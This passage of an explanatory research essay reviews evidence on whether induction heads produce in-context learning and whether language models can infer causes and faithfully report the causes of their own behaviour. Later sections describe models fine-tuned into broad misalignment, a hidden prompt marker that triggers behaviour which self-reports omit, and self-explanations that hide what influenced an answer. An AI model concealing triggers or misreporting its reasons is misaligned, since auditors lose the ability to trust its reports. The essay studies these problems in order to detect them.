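This weakens the shared-cause explanation, at least for small models. A one-layer model cannot combine heads from different layers, so that ability cannot be necessary for the jump. But the intervention may also affect the jump through other mechanisms, because it gives every head information about the previous token. Olsson and colleagues tested it only on models with one and two layers, and they consider it weak evidence about large models.

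### Removing the heads at test time

Ablating the heads tests whether a trained model uses them, regardless of what else formed at the same time. In small models without feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues found that almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. Ablation also lowered the score in small models with feed-forward layers, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret because in-context learning could also depend on interactions between the heads and those layers. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models.

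For large models, Olsson and colleagues offered examples instead. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the test for induction on random tokens also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another helped sort phrases such as "purple frog" into four numbered categories, putting about 65% of its attention on earlier examples from the right category. They therefore suspect that induction heads can match similar items as well as identical ones. A few selected heads make this plausible but don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

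### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied why induction heads form so suddenly in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). They trained a two-layer network on sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could answer reliably only by looking up the label in the prompt. Its accuracy stayed at 50% for a while and then jumped to over 99%.

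The trained network had several induction heads in its second layer. Disabling the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and disabling any other single head had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy with all the other second-layer heads disabled. Disabling only one head at a time would therefore have made every head look unimportant. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head active, it still learned the task, but more slowly, whichever head they chose.

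They then set parts of the circuit to their ideal values throughout training, a method they call clamping, so that the network had to learn only the rest:

| Part held at its ideal value | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Sudden |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Still sudden, with a similar shape |
| Everything the first layer contributes | Still sudden, but over in less than half the time |
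| The induction head's attention to the right label | Smooth |

In the last case, the network only had to learn to copy the label it was attending to. Singh and colleagues concluded from these and similar experiments that three parts interact: passing on the previous token, matching it with the current one, and copying the result.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how such parts can produce a jump. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, and let the circuit work perfectly when $abc=1$. If the loss is $(1-abc)^2/2$, gradient descent strengthens $a$ at the rate

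$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-abc)\,bc .$$

When $b$ and $c$ are weak, improving $a$ hardly helps, so $a$ grows slowly. If all three start at 0.1, their product takes about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.125 but only another 1.4 to reach 0.73. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, $a$ rises smoothly from the start. The data stay the same throughout, so the model can change suddenly without a sudden change in the data.

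Singh and colleagues also found that measurements at checkpoints could mislead. Copying seems to develop suddenly in an ordinary run, even if one supplies the other parts in ideal form at each checkpoint, because copying could not develop during that run until the other parts had. Only clamping those parts throughout training showed that copying by itself develops smoothly.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, restricted training even further. They used a similar lookup task and a simplified two-layer network with $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the vectors that represent items and labels. They proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large $D$ is, under three idealised conditions: all weights start at zero, each step uses the entire distribution of data, and no direction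 in the data is special.

In experiments by Muşat and colleagues, only three of the 19 numbers became large. One made each label attend to the item before it, another made the final item attend to the matching label, and the third made the network output that label. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed slightly sooner than usual. So on this task, the head can form and solve the task without any other learned structure.

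But in both experiments, the whole task is to look up an answer in the prompt. The experiments explain how induction heads form and show that the heads can produce this kind of in-context learning, but they cannot show whether a language model needs the heads to complete "Peru:" with "Lima".

### Training without practice at copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a one-billion-parameter language model without rewarding it for copying. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on a token if the same token has already followed the same predecessor in that text. In A B C A B, it ignores the loss on the second B, because A B has occurred before, but counts the loss on the second A. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

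Removing a third of the training signal might make any model worse at copying, so Şahin and colleagues also trained a control model whose training signal omitted the same number of randomly chosen tokens. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, the control with 93.5% and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was still about two-thirds lower than the ordinary model's.

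They then tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying it, such as naming capitals or forming plurals. Sometimes the right answer happens to appear in the examples anyway, so they also ran a version that excluded such examples:

| Average accuracy | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| All examples allowed | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| No example shares the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

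When no example shared the right answer, the ordinary model and the HAPAX model acquired the ability at similar times. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point put over 80% of their attention on the token that an induction head should attend to. In the HAPAX model only one did, and it developed gradually. Few-shot learning therefore does not depend on a sudden rise of strong induction heads when no example shares the right answer.

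The HAPAX model probably scores higher in the second row because it avoids repetition, which helps when the right answer never appears among the examples, and not because it is better at few-shot learning. When A has appeared before B and then appears again, HAPAX training ignores the cases where B follows and counts those where something else does. This rewards the model for avoiding repetition, as well as giving it less practice at copying. Of the ten HAPAX heads that most resembled induction heads, six lowered the probability of the token an induction head would copy, compared with two in the ordinary model.

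HAPAX also leaves open some possible roles for induction heads. A weak or gradually forming induction head might still help few-shot learning to develop. HAPAX removes credit only for exact repetition, whereas Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis includes heads that match similar items. Such heads could still have reduced the loss by matching "Peru" with earlier countries.

A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored repetitions with similar tokens, which removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Average accuracy fell to 10.9% with all examples allowed and 12.8% with only examples that didn't contain the right answer. Şahin and colleagues emphasise that on the second test this model still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where the difference was significant, but both its averages were below the ordinary model's. The random control had matched only the milder version, so the lower averages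 could mean that approximate matching matters or that the model lost too much other useful training.

The main comparison used one run of each kind. Two further seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### What the loss-based score measures

The HAPAX experiment also changed how to interpret Olsson and colleagues' score. The score jumped in the ordinary model but got worse over training in the HAPAX model, even though the HAPAX model learned the few-shot tasks about as well. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only positions where exact copying could not help, the ordinary model's jump disappeared.

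The score therefore mostly tracks copying, which may help explain an oddity that Olsson and colleagues had noticed. After the jump, two-layer models and a model with 13 billion parameters had nearly the same score. Larger models predicted text better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score subtracts out that early advantage.

### Other heads in finished models

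According to Şahin and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot tasks in finished models. Function-vector heads carry information about which task the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. Yin and Steinhardt also found that the loss-based score at the end of training depends strongly on induction heads but corresponds poorly to few-shot performance.

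This doesn't settle what role induction heads played earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt report correlational evidence that some of them later turn into function-vector heads, which would fit Xu's finding that many early induction heads do not last. If function-vector heads could form only this way, few-shot learning would require induction heads during training, even if the finished model could do without them. The HAPAX model makes this less likely, because it developed function-vector heads and relied on them despite having only one strong induction head.

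### Tracing the heads to training texts

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the texts that lead models to form induction heads. They adapted influence functions to estimate a text's effect on how well one head does its job, using only that head's weights. They applied this to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters during the period when the heads form. The most influential texts were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX and meaningless repeated strings.

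Chen and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining. Ignoring the most influential texts, which made up at most 10% of the data, delayed the heads or held them back, while duplicating these texts made the heads form earlier. Ignoring or duplicating random texts had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strengths either way, so the influential texts mainly affected when the heads formed rather than whether they did.

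The influential texts were spread evenly over training, although the heads formed suddenly. This is not surprising, since the data were shuffled and influence functions don't account for when the model read a text. Chen and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which they replaced influential texts from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential texts from earlier or later steps. The replacements also helped the heads form, and did so better than random texts.

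In another test, they ignored 95% of the texts in this period, and the heads still grew noticeably stronger. This looks like overdetermination, since many texts contain repetition. Pythia's batches contain about two million tokens, so even 5% of a batch has around 100,000 tokens from which to learn copying.

Someone who knew only when the heads appeared and searched the batches from that time for an unusual text would probably find nothing special. Those batches did strengthen the heads, but other batches would have done the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that the change comes once the model has had enough training. In Singh and colleagues' mathematical model, the jump likewise results from how far the parts have already developed. Varying the amount of one kind of text from the start of training is therefore a better way to find the cause of such a change than removing individual texts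 near the jump. The learning rate or the data mixture could still be a local cause if either changed at that moment, so both are worth checking.

### Did the texts act through the heads?

When Chen and colleagues made induction heads form earlier or later, the loss-based score also changed earlier or later. They call this direct causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning, but acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible.

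However, the experiment changed the training texts and did not directly manipulate the heads. Repetitive texts might strengthen both induction heads and other mechanisms that help a model use repetition. The score would then rise as the heads strengthened, even if the heads produced only part of it. Faster learning in general is an unlikely explanation, because adding the texts hardly changed the models' general language-modelling loss or their factual knowledge. A further experiment could add the same texts while clamping the heads so that they cannot form. If the score still rose earlier than it does without the added texts, the texts would be affecting it through another mechanism.

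### The claim that survives

In small models, there is strong evidence that induction heads produce most of the jump in the in-context learning score, as Olsson and colleagues define it. The jump consists largely of learning to copy repeated text, and ablating the heads removes most of it in the simplest models. The heads probably produce most of the jump in larger models too, but the evidence there is less direct.

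Few-shot tasks whose answer is in the prompt probably depend on induction heads as well. The HAPAX model did worse than the ordinary model on all but one of the copying tasks that showed a significant difference. For example, it scored 19.1% on choosing the first of three words, while the ordinary model scored 94.9%. Some of that gap may come from the HAPAX model's tendency to avoid repetition rather than its lack of strong induction heads.

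At the sizes tested, models can learn few-shot tasks that require a new answer without the sudden formation of strong induction heads, so the strong version of the claim fails for those tasks. The heads may still contribute. Chen and colleagues cite work by Crosbie and Shutova (2025) in which ablating induction heads impaired few-shot learning. That result is compatible with function-vector heads mattering more. It is also still unknown whether heads that match similar items are necessary. Testing this would require a language model in which no head can do such matching at any point in training, and a control that loses an equal amount of other training signal.

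## Can language models infer causes, including the causes of their own behaviour?

Researchers took several years to work out what induction heads do and do not cause, because each experiment left open an explanation that the next one had to test. Language models might be able to do some of this work. A model that could accurately report why it behaves as it does might make some of the experiments unnecessary.

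One argument that language models cannot infer causes is that they learn mostly by predicting recorded text, and correlations alone do not show which of two variables causes the other. Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only optimises some property of observed data cannot reason about actions or experiments, whatever its objective.

### Learning to experiment from recorded data

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that recorded data are not always observational. When a scientist sets a variable and records what happens, the record still describes an intervention when someone else reads it. A system that only reads such records cannot discover the causal structure of something new, but it may learn a strategy for doing so that it can use once it is able to act.

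Suppose the training data are records of an expert who meets a different causal graph each time. The expert first sets every variable in turn and then uses the results to reach a goal:

$$\underbrace{do(X_1=x_1),\;\dots,\;do(X_n=x_n)}_{\text{experiment}},\quad \underbrace{do(X_i=x)}_{\text{pursue the goal}} .$$

The first part is the same in every record, so it is easy to imitate. A learner that carries it out on a new graph will see what each variable affects, which is all the information it needs for the second part. Experiments are needed to find out whether a neural network would use that information.

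Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to imitate such an expert on graphs with five variables, A to E. In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly. They then tested the network on graphs in which D was the strongest influence on E, and asked it to make E as large as possible. It earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest E or acting on the variable most correlated with E. The network had to experiment on the new graph first, because observation alone was not enough.

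Another version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The expert experimented only on those five, and the network learned to do the same for sets of five that had not appeared in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters that was trained only to predict text. It played a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties, which is hidden from the player, determines which object earns a reward. The player can change an object to make it unique in one property, then pick it to see whether it earns the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples that used only two of the properties as the hidden one, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could solve the test, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had picked the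 examples that worked best for the first two properties, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt rather than what it would usually do.

So Pearl's argument does not rule out learning to experiment from text, since much text describes experiments and explains their results. However, these tests used small graphs without feedback and records of a near-perfect expert, whereas ordinary text also describes many bad experiments and wrong conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that learn by acting to develop more reliable strategies.

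### When an agent must have learned a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. Their theorem concerns agents that adapt without further training, unlike the relearning-speed test, which measures how quickly a model adapts when it is trained further.

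In their set-up, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision, and receives a utility $U$ that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is how far its policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\delta=\mathbb E^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb E^{\pi}[U].$$

The environment changes through local interventions or random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. If the agent has zero regret after every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If its regret is small, they are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model, in which the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$ and weak causal links may be missing.

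The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In the invented weather example, the chance of a storm is 43% when we observe a falling barometer but 16% when we turn the needle down ourselves. Suppose an agent wins a prize for correctly predicting whether there will be a storm. We tell it that we will turn the needle down and, with probability $q$, also produce a storm artificially. The chance of a storm is then

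$$q+(1-q)\times 0.16,$$

so a perfect agent starts to predict a storm when $q$ passes about 0.40. An agent that mistook the correlation for causation would use 0.43 instead of 0.16 and would switch at about 0.12. We can tell which of the two probabilities the agent relies on without looking inside it or asking it anything.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward. The patients there have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

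The theorem requires that the best decision depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent would not need to know anything about it. It also requires that the decision not influence the utility by changing the environment. This fits classifying images but not steering a car, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. The theorem also has rare exceptions, in which a variable changes how spread out the outcomes are but not their average, and so never affects the best decision.

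The most demanding condition is that the agent must do well after local interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe. Nobody has shown that a language model meets this condition, so the theorem does not establish that language models have complete causal models. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to still learn part of the causal structure.

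The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If two causal directions fit the training data equally well, as in the two-variable example with normal noise, no learner can work out from the data alone how to adapt to every change. Here, "learned a causal model" means that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions, even if the agent can't describe it.

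*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent with only immediate goals can act optimally without learning how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another. It also cautions that a model can fit an agent's behaviour even if the agent hasn't learned it, since some set of beliefs and goals fits even random behaviour.

### Inferring causes from text

Early tests of whether language models can infer causes from text were discouraging. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models from 2023 on statements about invented events, such as "event40 happened before event28". Because the events were invented, the models could not have read about their causes in pretraining. The researchers then checked whether a model rated it most likely that X causes Y, that Y causes X, or that neither causes the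 other.

At first, the models relied on word order. When the training statements always mentioned X before Y, the seven-billion-parameter model chose "X causes Y" for 93% of pairs if the test sentence also mentioned X first, but for only 2% if it mentioned Y first. Adding training statements with the opposite word order, such as "Y followed X", greatly reduced this effect.

The models then made a different mistake, inferring that X caused Y because X happened first, just as someone following Hume's rule might conclude that a falling barometer causes the storm that follows. Models of all three sizes did this more often than the one-in-three rate expected from guessing, and the larger models did it more often.

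Further fine-tuning removed the habit. Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others, then tested the model on pairs these statements had not covered. The model now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y", but in all these pairs X did cause Y in the graph that generated the data. Temporal order alone leaves both answers open, and the model had no "cannot tell" option. The fine-tuning therefore stopped the model from defaulting to "X causes Y", but there is no evidence that it taught the model to recognise when the data leave the question open.

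These results may be weak evidence about newer models, which can also reason in writing before they answer. More recently, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 292 academic papers that each contain a causal diagram. The researchers removed the diagrams and explicit references to them, then asked models to reconstruct each diagram from the remaining text. The diagrams averaged 25 variables and 37 arrows.

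| Model | Overall score (F1) | Arrow precision | Arrow recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.853 | 0.305 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.510 | 0.804 | 0.309 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.501 | 0.865 | 0.281 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.615 | 0.111 |

Precision measures how well the true diagram or the text supports the arrows a model drew, and recall measures how much of the true diagram the model captured. The overall score combines precision and recall for both variables and arrows, and a perfect score is 1. The best models drew mostly valid arrows but missed most of the arrows in the true diagram.

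A model can score badly on this test without reversing an arrow, so the test doesn't cleanly measure whether models get causal direction right. The diagrams represent the papers' assumptions, and about 12% of the variables do not appear in the text, so some arrows may be impossible to recover. However, Saklad and colleagues report that models still did poorly when they did not have to identify the variables, so finding the variables was not the only difficulty.

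Some evidence also suggests that recent models can choose useful experiments. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, mostly used Claude Opus 4.6 to investigate unexpected behaviour in other language models. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the investigating model renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma seems to have relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

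The investigating model ran between 5 and 15 experiments on each behaviour. Renaming the inputs was a good choice because it left the calculation unchanged, and trying further names helped to show why "max" and "min" mattered. But Karvonen and colleagues did not score how well the model chose its experiments, and they think many of its explanations are partly wrong or miss important causes. They also had to filter experiments that changed several things at once (fat-handed interventions) out of their evaluation data.

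### Why a self-explanation may be only a plausible story

Asking a model why it did something takes much less work than running 15 experiments, but the model can give a plausible answer without using any information about what caused its behaviour. It generates explanations as it generates any other text, and it has learned from many explanations of what people and machines do.

A model may describe its own behaviour accurately just by guessing. Suppose it claims to prefer honest friends to dishonest ones, and its choices match. Common sense could have produced both the claim and the choices, so someone who knew nothing about the model could have made the same claim. A better test uses tendencies that nobody could guess.

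*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applied this idea to Qwen3 models. Without fine-tuning on preferences, all but the smallest model described their preferences more accurately than chance, probably because of common sense. The researchers then trained the models on 100 characters with randomly generated preferences. Only the 32-billion-parameter model showed signs that it could also report these random preferences, although its training had never included self-reports.

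In one 32-billion-parameter run, self-report accuracy rose sharply to 0.83 by checkpoint 3,000, while task performance had improved only modestly, to 0.92. The researchers compared this checkpoint with an earlier one whose reports were poor and found that the later model responded to ablations five or six layers earlier. They suggest that information about the preferences has to move to the right layers before the model can report it. Comparing two checkpoints cannot establish this, because much else changes between them. An experiment that kept the information out of those layers throughout training would provide better evidence.

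*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that language models' statements about themselves are usually generic. Fine-tuning improved the models' predictions of their own tendency to agree with statements, but it also changed that tendency. A model might learn to report correctly how it behaved before fine-tuning but be wrong about how it behaves now. The researchers therefore recommend measuring the behaviour again after fine-tuning and scoring the predictions against the new result.

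### Describing tendencies acquired in fine-tuning

Some fine-tuned models can describe habits that their training examples demonstrated but never named. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, credit this finding to Betley and colleagues and investigate how little fine-tuning the ability requires. They trained one model to choose risky gambles over safe payments and another to write insecure code. Others played a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word before the model says it.

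Afterwards, the researchers asked the models about themselves. The risk-taking model had to say whether it preferred "risk" or "safety". They also told it that developers had fine-tuned it to behave in a particular way with lotteries, and asked what that way was.

Bozoukov and colleagues used a very restricted form of fine-tuning, which changes only one layer and leaves its original weight matrix $W$ fixed. For an input $x$, the layer's output becomes

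$$h=Wx+\alpha\,(a^{\top}x)\,b .$$

Training adjusts only the vectors $a$ and $b$, while $\alpha$ is constant, so for any input $x$ the change can only push the output along the single direction $b$, by an amount that depends on $x$. This was enough for the model to give the expected self-description in 100% of its answers about risk and 85% of its answers about code. In the game, the figures were 66% and 56% for the two secret words. Steering, which adds one constant vector to the activity of an unmodified model, worked about as well.

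As a check, they swapped the vectors between tasks. With the insecure-code vectors and questions about risk, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of answers were the expected ones. The vectors therefore do not just make a model admit to any bad habit.

The model's description of itself may still have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. A vector that makes risk more prominent in everything the model writes would lead it both to choose gambles and to answer "risk" when asked about itself. The vector would cause both the behaviour and the description, and the model would need no information about its own behaviour. One test is to ask the same model what a stranger prefers. If it also answers "risk" for the stranger, its answer about itself is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

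### Testing explanations by changing the prompt

Two studies from 2026 scored models' accounts of their own behaviour against experiments on the same models. In the first, *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026), a model answered a question after seeing a suggested answer in the prompt, for example from the user. The model then had to state which of the supplied information it had relied on, or write "none". To check the statement, the researchers asked the question four more times without the suggestion.

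They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it but gave the same answer in at most one of the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model had not followed it, or had followed it but gave the same answer in at least three repeats anyway. They left out cases in which the model had followed the suggestion and gave the same answer in exactly two repeats.

The score is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

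$$\tfrac12\big[P(\text{credits it}\mid\text{influential})+P(\text{does not credit it}\mid\text{not influential})\big].$$

A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.5. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference, so it scored only 0.53.

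Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on their own answers, replacing only the final statement with the correct one. They compared this with several controls, here for Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Balanced accuracy of the final statement |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.49 |
| Told to name only information that changed its answer | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned to mention the influence in its reasoning | 0.50 |
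| Fine-tuned on statements shuffled between examples | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned on correct statements | 0.86 |

The shuffled statements were a placebo, like the random rewards given to Qwen in mathematics, but unlike those rewards they had no effect. The model fine-tuned to mention influences in its reasoning did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but this did not carry over to the final statement, which users see. Three other models also improved with correct statements, to between 0.85 and 0.90.

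These scores overstate the models' ability, because a rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree scores between 0.76 and 0.89. Models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them, so agreement is often good evidence of influence. Among answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule is no better than chance. On those answers, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, so the model had learned something beyond the rule.

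The training examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The skill transferred partly to other kinds of information. The score rose from 0.68 to 0.79 for suggestions from someone claiming expertise, but hardly changed for notes in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. A model trained only on user suggestions got worse at judging tool outputs. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because it had learned to credit either the user or no source at all.

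The labels measure whether the answer depended on the suggestion, so they miss overdetermination. If the model knew the answer and also read it in the prompt, removing the suggestion doesn't change the answer, and the label is "not influential" even if the model used the suggestion.

Karvonen and colleagues tested a wider range of causes, using the experiments from their investigations of unexpected behaviour. They asked models whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a specific behaviour, such as whether renaming "max" and "min" would change Gemma's description of the code. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. They excluded edits with effects in between.

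They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer such questions about their own responses. Both models got better at answering questions about new behaviours, including those in conversations from a different source. The models also got better at judging whether a hint planted in the prompt had changed their answer, although the training had not targeted hints.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger model correctly attributed its answer to a planted hint 68% of the time, up from 59%, but the smaller one did not improve. On other behaviours, the explanations helped weak models predict what edits would do but misled strong ones, because they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong.

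### Do models know more about themselves than an observer does?

The improvement does not show that the models have special access to their own workings. Claude Opus 4.8 saw only the same conversation and predicted new behaviours about as well as the trained models did. Karvonen and colleagues also tested this more directly by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. A model with useful private information should predict its own behaviour better than the other model could after the same training, but neither model did.

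*Looking Inward* (2024) had reached a different conclusion with a similar design. Models trained to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts predicted them better than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions adapted when the researchers changed the models' behaviour. The difference in conclusions may come from the tasks. A model could predict a property of its answer by partly working out the answer, but to predict the effect of an edit, it would have to compare two answers, one of them to a prompt it has not been given.

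Being able to predict its own individual answers also does not seem to give a model knowledge of its general tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that in models trained to simulate their own answers, the average score for describing their tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 for a Llama model and from 0.13 to 0.20 for a Qwen model.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus 4.8 access to three tools that read a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved Opus 4.8's predictions about the effects of edits. Their output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never an explanation of how the two were connected. One tool's output contained an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and other interventions because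 these would come close to running the experiment. The result therefore applies only to tools that read activity without changing it.

### Can a model report what its training changed?

Both of these studies test influences in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues state that they do not use "explanation" to mean an account of the training data that produced a behaviour. A model might correctly report that the words "max" and "min" misled it without knowing why its training left it open to that mistake.

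Questions about training are harder to score because each label may require another training run. They may also be harder for the model to answer. In the invented medical example, fine-tuning on gardening would have produced most of the same gain, but the medical model could plausibly attribute all of the gain to the medical content. Even a perfect record of its own training run would not show what the gardening data would have done.

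A model might still be able to report what changed in it, even if it could not identify the cause. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tests this. Its method uses the fine-tuning data to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the acquired behaviour, and produces a first-person report. The reports contained useful information in every setting tested, and made about half as many false claims as reports from an earlier method.

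Two results suggest that the reports did more than summarise the fine-tuning data. Three of the models had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, as the insecure-code models did, and their reports mostly described the broad behaviour instead of the narrow examples. When the researchers compared checkpoints, they also found that the reports tracked the state of the model rather than which dataset it was trained on.

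But the reports leave out the conditions that trigger a behaviour. A model that switches to French whenever a certain marker appears in the prompt reports that it switches to French, without mentioning the marker. An auditor who tested this claim on ordinary prompts would conclude it was false. The method also requires the training data or similar data, and the researchers have tested it only on models fine-tuned on example answers, not on models trained with reinforcement learning.

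*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks at changes in safety-related behaviour that nobody deliberately trained. To produce reference reports, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compare answers from before and after fine-tuning and describe the differences. They told it not to speculate about training data, rewards or causes. A self-report that matched such a reference perfectly would show that the fine-tuned model knew how its behaviour had changed, but not that it knew which part of its training was responsible.

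Language models can sometimes guess what in the training data caused a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues looked at published cases in which researchers had used an interpretability tool to explain odd behaviour. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the explanation was that fine-tuning prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not. Claude Opus could suggest this cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Such guesses can help researchers decide which data to inspect first, but an outside model can make them without any self-knowledge. Plausible guesses about training are also often wrong, as were those of machine-learning researchers who tried to predict the side effects of ordinary-looking datasets.

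A direct test would need models that behave alike for different reasons. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuning on bad medical advice can produce similar misalignment. Researchers could fine-tune copies of the same model on one dataset or the other, choose copies whose answers to general questions look the same, and ask each copy which kind of data had changed it. As a baseline, a second model would try to identify the data from the general answers alone. If the copies did better than the second model, they would have some information about their training that those answers did not reveal.
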